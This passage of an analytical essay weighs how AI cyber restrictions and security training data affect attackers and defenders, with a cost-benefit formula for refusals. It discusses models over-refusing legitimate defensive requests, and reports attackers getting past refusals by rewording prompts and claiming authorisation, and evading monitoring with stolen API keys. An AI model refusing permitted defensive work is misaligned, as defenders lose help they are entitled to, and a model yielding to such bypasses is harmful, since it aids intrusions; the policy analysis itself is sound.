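The extra text helped with specialist material but not with broader security questions, many of which Llama had presumably already learned to answer from ordinary web pages. Its SecBench score fell by about as much as scores vary between runs, but its MMLU score fell by much more than that, so the model did lose a little general knowledge.

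Llama 3.1-70B (right-hand column) had no extra security training, but it beat Foundation-Sec-8B on three of the four security tests. A larger model evidently picks up much of this knowledge from general training data, which matters for anyone extrapolating from these results.

That general data may already be short of security text that defenders use for reference, because developers' filters can remove it by accident. Entries in CVE are full of version numbers, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Kassianik and colleagues found that the English-language filter used for FineWeb, a popular training set, would reject some of them, and that a well-known quality filter rejects a page from the ATT&CK catalogue. They turned off most filters of this kind.

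### Reading about security, or practising the test?

A year later, Alibaba reported a larger gain in the *XekRung Technical Report* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026). The team further trained Qwen3-8B in three main stages: continued pretraining on 5 billion tokens of security text, fine-tuning on about 300,000 example requests and answers, and reinforcement learning on about 120,000 prompts, 70% of them about security. The average over 15 security tests rose from 72.0% to 81.0%. The average over 35 general tests fell from 73.3% to 72.5%, but some individual scores changed much more. For example, a reading-comprehension score fell from 69.6% to 56.0%, while the score on a harder version of MMLU rose from 62.2% to 70.4%.

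Zeng and colleagues write that every stage contributed, but they don't report scores between stages, so nobody else can calculate how much of the gain came from each. The results on individual tests give some indication.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | XekRung-8B | Did reinforcement learning reward this task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench: naming attack techniques in a report | 25.4 | 73.4 | Yes |
| CTIBench: matching a flaw to its type | 54.5 | 77.3 | Yes |
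| CTIBench: predicting a flaw's severity | 84.2 | 92.1 | Yes |
| CTIBench: threat-intelligence questions | 37.6 | 70.5 | No |
| Average of the other 11 tests | 79.9 | 82.0 | No |

The four CTIBench tests account for about four-fifths of XekRung's total gain, and the model was trained on three of those tasks with reinforcement learning. On the fourth, Alibaba reported a 33-point gain over the original Qwen3-8B, which scored 37.6%. Ovadia and colleagues gave the same Qwen3-8B the same questions and measured 58.2%, so much of that gain may come from how Alibaba prompted the original model. The average gain on the other 11 tests was about two points. Most of XekRung's improvement therefore seems to come from practice on particular tasks, with a smaller contribution from training on security text.

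### The same model with and without one stage

Ovadia and colleagues at the company Dream separated the effect of mid-training from that of fine-tuning. They gave two copies of the Qwen3-8B base model the same fine-tuning, but first mid-trained one copy on vulnerability records, attack catalogues, detection rules and vendors' guidance, which another language model had rewritten as explanations, textbook chapters and short questions with answers.

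That copy scored 4.8 points higher on average across 13 tests. Its largest gain was 15.7 points, at recognising attack techniques in threat reports, which is close to work analysts do. It did slightly worse on a small set of basic computer security questions.

The second-largest gain was on a test that gave the model a vulnerable function and its patched version and required it to classify both correctly. Mid-training raised the score from 2.9% to 14.0%, but guessing at random on each function would get both right 25% of the time, so neither copy of the model could do the task.

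Training on security text also seemed to make later reinforcement learning more effective. When Ovadia and colleagues applied reinforcement learning on three security tasks, their finished model, which had already been trained on security text, outperformed the original Qwen3-8B throughout. If that holds generally, a model trained on little security text may also improve less from reinforcement learning on security tasks.

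Defenders using a small open-weight model could restore some of its lost capability themselves. The mid-training took just over two hours on eight high-end chips, although someone first had to assemble and check the text.

### Why adding data is only indirect evidence

All these base models had already been trained on a good deal of security text. The first explanation of a memory bug probably teaches a model more than the thousandth, so the gains from adding more security text may understate what a model would lose if it had never seen any.

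Model size complicates this further because the evidence on its effect is mixed. The full MiST training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average by 13.1 points and a 32-billion-parameter model's by 8.6, which might suggest that larger models depend less on security data, though the larger one started from a different kind of checkpoint. In the filtering experiments by Rathi and Radford on medicine and by Maiwald and colleagues on viral proteins, larger models lost more. Both patterns could hold, because a larger model learns more from the security text it sees in training. It therefore has less to gain from extra text and more to lose if a developer removes all security text.

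The largest model in this evidence, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, improved a lot, but it was trained on examples of practice. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained it on records of another model's successful security work. They tested it on CyberGym, where the model has an hour to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the patched one. Its success rate rose from 29.6% to 58.1%.

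The trained model improved partly by learning good debugging habits. It compiled programs with a memory-error detector 1,795 times across the test, compared with 155 before training. Yang and colleagues also found that GLM-5.2 did slightly better in 15 minutes with a written procedure in its prompt than in an hour without one. A defender could supply that kind of knowledge without training the model. The researchers also trained their model on patching and security questions, but left equally rigorous tests of those to future work.

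These tests also differ greatly from incident response, such as reconstructing the Hugging Face break-in from its logs. A model can recall a technique's catalogue number and still fail to identify the technique in a log. Ovadia and colleagues say they did not comprehensively test log analysis, incident triage or long agent tasks, and Alibaba has not yet reported XekRung's results on agent tests.

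Developers of models for defenders train them on attack material. XekRung's data included proof-of-concept exploits, and MiST's included scripts that imitate attacks. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 11.8 billion tokens. About a quarter of their hand-picked, categorised text covered offensive skills such as penetration testing. The model beat comparable models by up to 5.6 points on security tests. But none of these researchers reports training a version without the attack material, so their results can't show whether removing only that material would hurt defenders.

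### Four defensive tasks

How much a defender loses probably depends on the job. The claims below are inferred from how the work is done, with some support from the experiments above.

Writing detection rules is probably the defensive task that depends most on security text. Analysts write rules in specialised languages such as YARA, which describes suspicious files, and Zeng and colleagues say that general training data severely underrepresents these languages. A model can get the grammar from a manual pasted into the prompt, but it is harder to know what traces an attack leaves and which harmless programs leave similar ones. A model learns that from detailed descriptions of attacks, which a filter aimed at attackers would remove.

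Explaining malware takes both programming and security knowledge. Any good programmer can follow a malicious script, and decoding the hidden data at Hugging Face was mostly ordinary programming. But analysts often have only the compiled program, and general training data contains little output from the tools that turn compiled programs back into readable code. A model that had never read about malware might describe each step correctly without realising that the steps together hide the program inside another one.

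Security text helps a model rank flaws by urgency for defenders because it covers the scoring system and the kinds of flaw attackers favour. Qwen3-8B already scored 84% at predicting severity before Alibaba's training, so general data seems to cover much of this knowledge. Urgency also depends on whether attackers are using the flaw this week and whether they can reach the affected machine. No training set contains this information, so the defender or an agent has to look it up in any case.

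Patching probably depends least on security text. The fix for a memory bug is often a simple length check, and the hard part is understanding the surrounding code. *SecPI* (2026) trained models on equally large sets of programming problems, with and without security-critical ones, and the share of secure code rose in every case. But all the training examples came from prompts that asked for secure code, so the models may have learned to use security knowledge they already had. A model without that knowledge might still fix the reported bug but miss another way to trigger it.

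### The missing experiment

To measure the loss, a developer would train three versions of one model: one on all the data, one without attack material but with defensive guides and advisories, and one without any security material. The developer would replace the removed material with other text so that all three versions trained for the same length. Later training would also be the same for all three, with no security tasks and no training to refuse, because a refusal could look like a missing skill.

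The developer would then score each version on pairs of tasks built around the same flaw or break-in.

| Attack task | Defence task |
|---|---|
| Write a working exploit for a flaw | Patch the flaw so that the exploit fails and the program still passes its own tests |
| Break into a simulated network | Reconstruct the same break-in from the network's logs |
| Change a malicious program so that a detection rule misses it | Write a rule that catches the changed program and ignores harmless ones |

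The defence and attack tasks must be equally hard. If the version trained on all the data solved 95% of the defence tasks and 50% of the attack tasks, filtering might seem harmless to defenders only because the defence tasks were too easy to reveal a loss. Ideally, that version would solve about half of each set, and human experts would need similar times for both.

The task sets must also be large. If each version tried every task once, the developer would need roughly 400 tasks of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 50% to 40%. This estimate assumes the versions' results are independent, and comparing them task by task would reduce the number needed. Showing that attack skill fell more than defence skill would take even more tasks.

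Adding ordinary programming tasks to the evaluation would show whether the filter had damaged general skill. Repeating the defence tasks with manuals and advisories in the prompt would show how much of the loss defenders could recover by supplying such documents themselves.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment, though a developer may have run one privately. Ovadia and colleagues varied the security text but did not test attack tasks. Glarou and Jaggi cite cyber misuse as one reason for their work on removing knowledge, but they removed medical knowledge.

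Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, came close to testing this in a different way. They trained an attack model and a defence model from the same 80-billion-parameter open model. Of the functions the defence model flagged as vulnerable, 90% really were. But they did not score the two models on each other's tasks or report how the original model did. Those scores could have tested their claim that optimising one model for both jobs is "structurally impossible". They also present the models as their own product line, SuperIntel, so they have an interest in the answer.

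Moonshot could run part of the experiment soonest by giving the defence tasks to its two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one trained with the cyberattack data and one without it.

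## Do the restrictions prevent more harm than they cause?

Restrictions probably prevent more harm than they cause when they are limited to advanced attack work that open-weight models do badly, such as writing exploits for well-protected software. They are harder to justify when they also stop routine malware analysis and incident response, because attackers can do most routine work with other models. Both judgements are uncertain because nobody appears to have published what share of security requests comes from attackers or how much harm the average refusal prevents.

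### Weighing two kinds of refusal

A refusal does good when it stops an attacker and harm when it stops a defender. The net benefit of a restriction is:

*A·d·(1 − s)·H − D·f·(1 − r)·B*

*A* and *D* are the numbers of requests from attackers and defenders, and *d* and *f* are the shares of each that the model refuses. *H* is the average harm from answering an attack request, and *B* is the average benefit from answering a defensive one. Some people who meet a refusal will switch to another model or method (*substitution*), which lets attackers recover a share *s* of the lost value and defenders a share *r*.

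Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 security requests, 1% of them malicious. It refuses 95% of the malicious requests and 12.2% of the defensive ones, the rate Campbell and colleagues reported from the student competition. It blocks 9,500 attack requests and 120,780 defensive ones. If nobody can get the same help elsewhere, the restriction does more good than harm only if blocking an attack request prevents, on average, more than 12.7 times as much harm as blocking a defensive request causes.

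| Substitution | Attack requests blocked × (1 − *s*) | Defensive requests blocked × (1 − *r*) | *H* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 | 120,780 | 12.7 *B* |
| Attackers recover 80%, defenders 50% | 1,900 | 60,390 | 31.8 *B* |
| Attackers recover 50%, defenders 80% | 4,750 | 24,156 | 5.1 *B* |

Every input except *f* is illustrative, and *f* comes from models released in 2024. Changing one input at a time shows how much the result depends on each.

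| Change to the example without substitution | *H* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% of requests are malicious | 128 *B* |
| 10% of requests are malicious | 1.2 *B* |
| The model refuses only 50% of attack requests | 24.2 *B* |
| The model refuses only 3% of defensive requests | 3.1 *B* |

A developer can measure *d* and *f* fairly well by testing its model, and can lower *f* by offering verified access. The share of malicious requests is much harder to measure, because attackers lie about what they are doing.

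A restriction can also pass this test overall and still be too strict, so a developer needs to compare each level of strictness with the next. In Anthropic's evaluation, Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6% of malicious requests and failed to help with 0.3% of permitted ones. With the mix of requests in the example, its refusals would be worthwhile if *H* were more than 0.36 times *B*. Claude Mythos 5 refused 90.7% and failed to help with 1.0%. Moving from Opus 5's rates to Mythos 5's would block 710 more attack requests and 6,930 more defensive ones, so the extra strictness would be worthwhile only if *H* were more than 9.8 times *B*. Anthropic's evaluation was small, so the real differences between the models could be much larger or smaller.

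### How much is one request worth?

A single attacker using language models can do serious damage. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* describes one person who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker typed 1,088 prompts and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records.

Most malicious requests do far less harm. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, mainly malware, and some of those tools may never have reached a victim. Only 6.5% had used it for *lateral movement*, or moving from one machine to another inside a network. When accounts were grouped by tactic, these 54 had the highest average risk score.

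*H* should therefore be the average for the requests that a model refuses. A classifier that catches people moving through a live network prevents more harm per refusal than one that catches beginners writing malware. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has adjusted its classifiers to look for the techniques that its riskiest users share.

Multiplying an average by a number of requests also treats each request as separate, but attacks and investigations both take many steps. The Mexican attacker would presumably have reworded a refused prompt, so refusing one of the 1,088 prompts would not have saved 180,000 records. A defender can also lose more than the one answer that was refused. If a model refused 12.2% of requests at random, an investigation that needed ten answers would have a 73% chance of at least one refusal.

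*B* can depend on speed. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) examined attacks on flaws with a published proof of concept. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation it observed happened within 48 hours of the proof's publication. A defender who applied for verified access only after a new flaw appeared might wait through most of that period.

### Saxe's case for wide access

The security writer Joshua Saxe thinks restrictions clearly cause more harm than they prevent. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that developers should make advanced security abilities widely available in closed models, watch for abuse and respond to it quickly.

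Saxe's reasons bear on almost every term in the formula:

- Attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams can monitor and block them. That would make *A* small.
- Open-weight models are only a few months behind, and attackers can remove their safety training and train them further for hacking. That would make *s* high.
- A skilled, well-resourced team can already break into any organisation it wants, so AI adds little to what it can do. That would make *H* small for such teams.
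- Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it. That would make *D* and *B* large.

Saxe also objects to measures that pass security questions to weaker models, such as the one Anthropic uses with Fable. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe worries that such measures will hold back start-ups and independent researchers who build things for defenders.

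The proposal would replace refusals with monitoring, so the benefit of refusals should include only harm that monitoring would not have prevented. Monitoring has to be very fast to prevent much harm. A ban the next day would have come too late in two break-ins described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on attackers the company had caught. In one, at a software company, only hours passed between first access and bulk theft of data. In the other, the attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

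Attackers can also hide from monitoring by using somebody else's account. Anthropic describes a politically motivated, French-speaking hacker who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen API keys. The attacker switched between keys so that the traffic blended in with that of their owners, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Refusals did not stop this attacker either, but a company's report on the attackers it caught can't show how many others gave up after a refusal.

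### Which models do attackers use?

The evidence contradicts Saxe's claim that attackers will mostly avoid closed models. The spies, criminals and hacktivist in Anthropic's cyber cases, which run from December 2025 to August 2026, all used its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had Claude rebuild its malware whenever a security product began to detect it.

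Anthropic can see only its own service, so its cases don't show how many attackers prefer something else. Attackers' own machines provide better evidence of this. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of a WIRED article, reports that CrowdStrike examined servers that four hacking groups had left open to the internet. Between May and August, the groups used mostly Claude, along with open-weight DeepSeek models. They got round the safeguards, often by presenting the work as authorised testing.

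These groups were already running open-weight models and still did most of their work with Claude, so Claude presumably gave them something that DeepSeek did not. But groups that leave their servers open are careless, and more careful groups may be more likely to keep their work on private models.

Attackers also try to get access to closed models. Criminals steal API keys and sell them through brokers. This is weak evidence that attackers prefer closed models, because a stolen key also provides free computing and hides the user's identity. A Russian-speaking attacker in Anthropic's report targeted about 30 AI companies in four days, specifically to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed.

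Some products sold to criminals as independent models also depend on closed ones. Google found that one, Xanthorox, relied partly on jailbroken commercial models. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), an expert named Walton said hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models require considerable expertise and computing power.

Other evidence supports Saxe. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI (Deccan Chronicle, *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, 2026). DeepSeek's models were popular with these groups, though TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* also describes cybercriminals moving to private, local systems. Antipov's *Хакеры массово бойкотируют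 ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* (2026) even describes a mass boycott of the three best-known closed models, but the servers CrowdStrike examined make a boycott on that scale hard to believe.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) studied "uncensored" open-weight models, which people have altered to refuse less. The researchers collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums. Of these, 62.5% promoted applications built on such models, and most of the others shared instructions for building one. That shows a real trade in substitutes, but the researchers found the listings by searching for the names of uncensored models, so the figures don't measure how popular those models are compared with Claude or ChatGPT.

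The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers it almost certain that, until 2027, most threat groups will use or adapt commercial and open-source models, while only highly capable states will be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and points out that the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. The lack of such activity may be a sign that strict restrictions work, but Fable was available for only about two of the nine months that the cases cover, and some misuse may have gone undetected. Attackers could also get what they needed from Opus and Sonnet. If they did, Fable's safeguards denied them only the extra capability that Fable would have given them over those models.

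### How much do attackers lose by switching?

The restrictions probably prevent little harm from ordinary break-ins. None of the operations in Anthropic's report depended on a technique new to defenders. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and AI let them work faster and reach more victims. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that such "workaday hacking" no longer needs the best models.

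Open-weight models are not expensive either. AISI calculated that a long run on one of its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on the developers' prices for online access, which lets an attacker use an open-weight model without owning the hardware to run it. The company providing access could monitor the attacker's requests, however, which is a reason to run the model privately despite the difficulty. CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits.

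Attackers lose more capability by switching to an open-weight model when the work is advanced. In the July tests on Chrome's V8 engine, the most capable models wrote complete exploits for about half the flaws, while the open-weight Kimi K3 wrote none. If the best closed models refused to write a complete V8 exploit, an attacker had no comparable open-weight model to use instead. The gap may have narrowed since, because K3.1 Pro is much stronger than K3.

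*s* is therefore likely to be high for phishing or scanning a network and low for exploiting well-protected software. This difference is the best reason to aim restrictions narrowly. Refusing to help with advanced exploit development denies attackers something they can't easily replace. It also affects fewer defenders than refusing all malware questions, though penetration testers and vulnerability researchers would need verified access.

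### Slowing less skilled attackers

If skilled teams gain little from AI because they could already break in, as Saxe argues, then people who could not break in before have the most to gain. They are also less able to set up an open-weight model, so a refusal is more likely to stop them.

OALABS, a group of security researchers, obtained the complete records of one such person, a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies. He revealed his identity by editing his CV on a computer he was using for the attacks. He used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and the researchers were struck by how little he had to contribute. He often typed a vague request, and Claude found the exposed services, wrote the exploit and collected the data.

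He is the kind of attacker restrictions should stop, but they hardly slowed him down. According to Uren, the two models flagged policy violations only ten times in more than 1,000 sessions. Each time, he got past the refusal by rewording the request less aggressively and repeating that he had permission. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he had also copied at least one Claude installation from a software developer.

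If a model refused only 1% of attack requests and still refused 12.2% of defensive ones, *H* would have to be more than 1,200 times *B* for the refusals to be worthwhile. That ratio is too high for these models, which probably refused far fewer defenders than the 2024 models did. But real attackers try again, so *d* should be the share of attackers who still don't have an answer after several attempts.

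The number of attackers like him may be growing. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of their study year to 56% in the second. People with low or medium skill increasingly used Claude inside victims' networks as well as for preparation. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

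Uren concludes that guardrails can't do much, because nobody can tell criminal hacking from authorised work without more context, and that governments should concentrate on improving security. The need for more context is as much a reason to check users' identities as to give up on restrictions.

### What can defenders do with a few months' warning?

The main official argument for restriction is that it gains time. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in open-weight models. The lower figure comes from short, specific tasks, where GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older, and the higher figure comes from cyber ranges, where it matched one almost seven months older. CAISI's tests also matched GLM-5.2 with the model that was four months older. In autumn, K3.1 Pro equalled Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges between four and five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

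In the formula, *s* is low when a closed model gains an ability and rises as open-weight models catch up. A restriction therefore prevents harm mainly before open-weight models catch up, and has a lasting effect only if defenders use that time well. Martin reports that the National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

AISI says the lag gives "cyber defenders with access to the most capable closed systems" a chance to prepare. Defenders benefit much less if the model refuses them as it refuses attackers. They may know what is coming, but they can't use the model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. The lag therefore supports giving defenders early access to a strong model, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, but it is a poor argument for refusing everyone. Saxe would also give defenders a head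 start, but by opening closed models to everybody and catching abusers afterwards.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 provided a partial test of what happens when an open-weight model catches up with a restricted one. Axios reported that Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards because it was concerned about how good the model was at hacking. More than a month after the weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the model had reached the level of Claude Mythos with little public sign of harm. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released Mythos as an open-weight model in April.

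A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some people called Black October, then affected GitLab and other widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. The same month, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that hackers were becoming "AI agent babysitters".

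These events don't settle the argument. A rise in disclosures partly reflects defenders' success, because every disclosure is a flaw that somebody found and reported. Lambert also gives an example of why a flaw may not lead to harm. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

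The lack of visible damage in the month after GLM-5.3's release is also weak evidence about whether the restriction was needed in April. By then, Glasswing's members had been using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws for nearly five months. If that work is why GLM-5.3 did little visible damage, the restriction succeeded. Saxe's observation in July that "the sky is not falling" is weak evidence too, because the most capable models were restricted for most of the period he described.

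### Defenders can switch too

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 after commercial models' guardrails blocked its log analysis, so in that case *r* was high. Other defenders might manage nearly as well. Aspen Digital, a policy organisation, cites tests by Graphistry and Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 performed well against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, at half the cost. But most organisations don't have Hugging Face's experience of running models, and many aren't allowed to send customer data to an unfamiliar provider.

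Attackers and defenders often switch to the same models. If both recover the same share of what they lost, the restriction matters less to each, but the comparison between *H* and *B* doesn't change. A government ban on Chinese open-weight models would reduce the defenders' share (*r*) more than the attackers' (*s*), because companies would obey the ban and criminals would not. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that such a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the US models that had refused to help.
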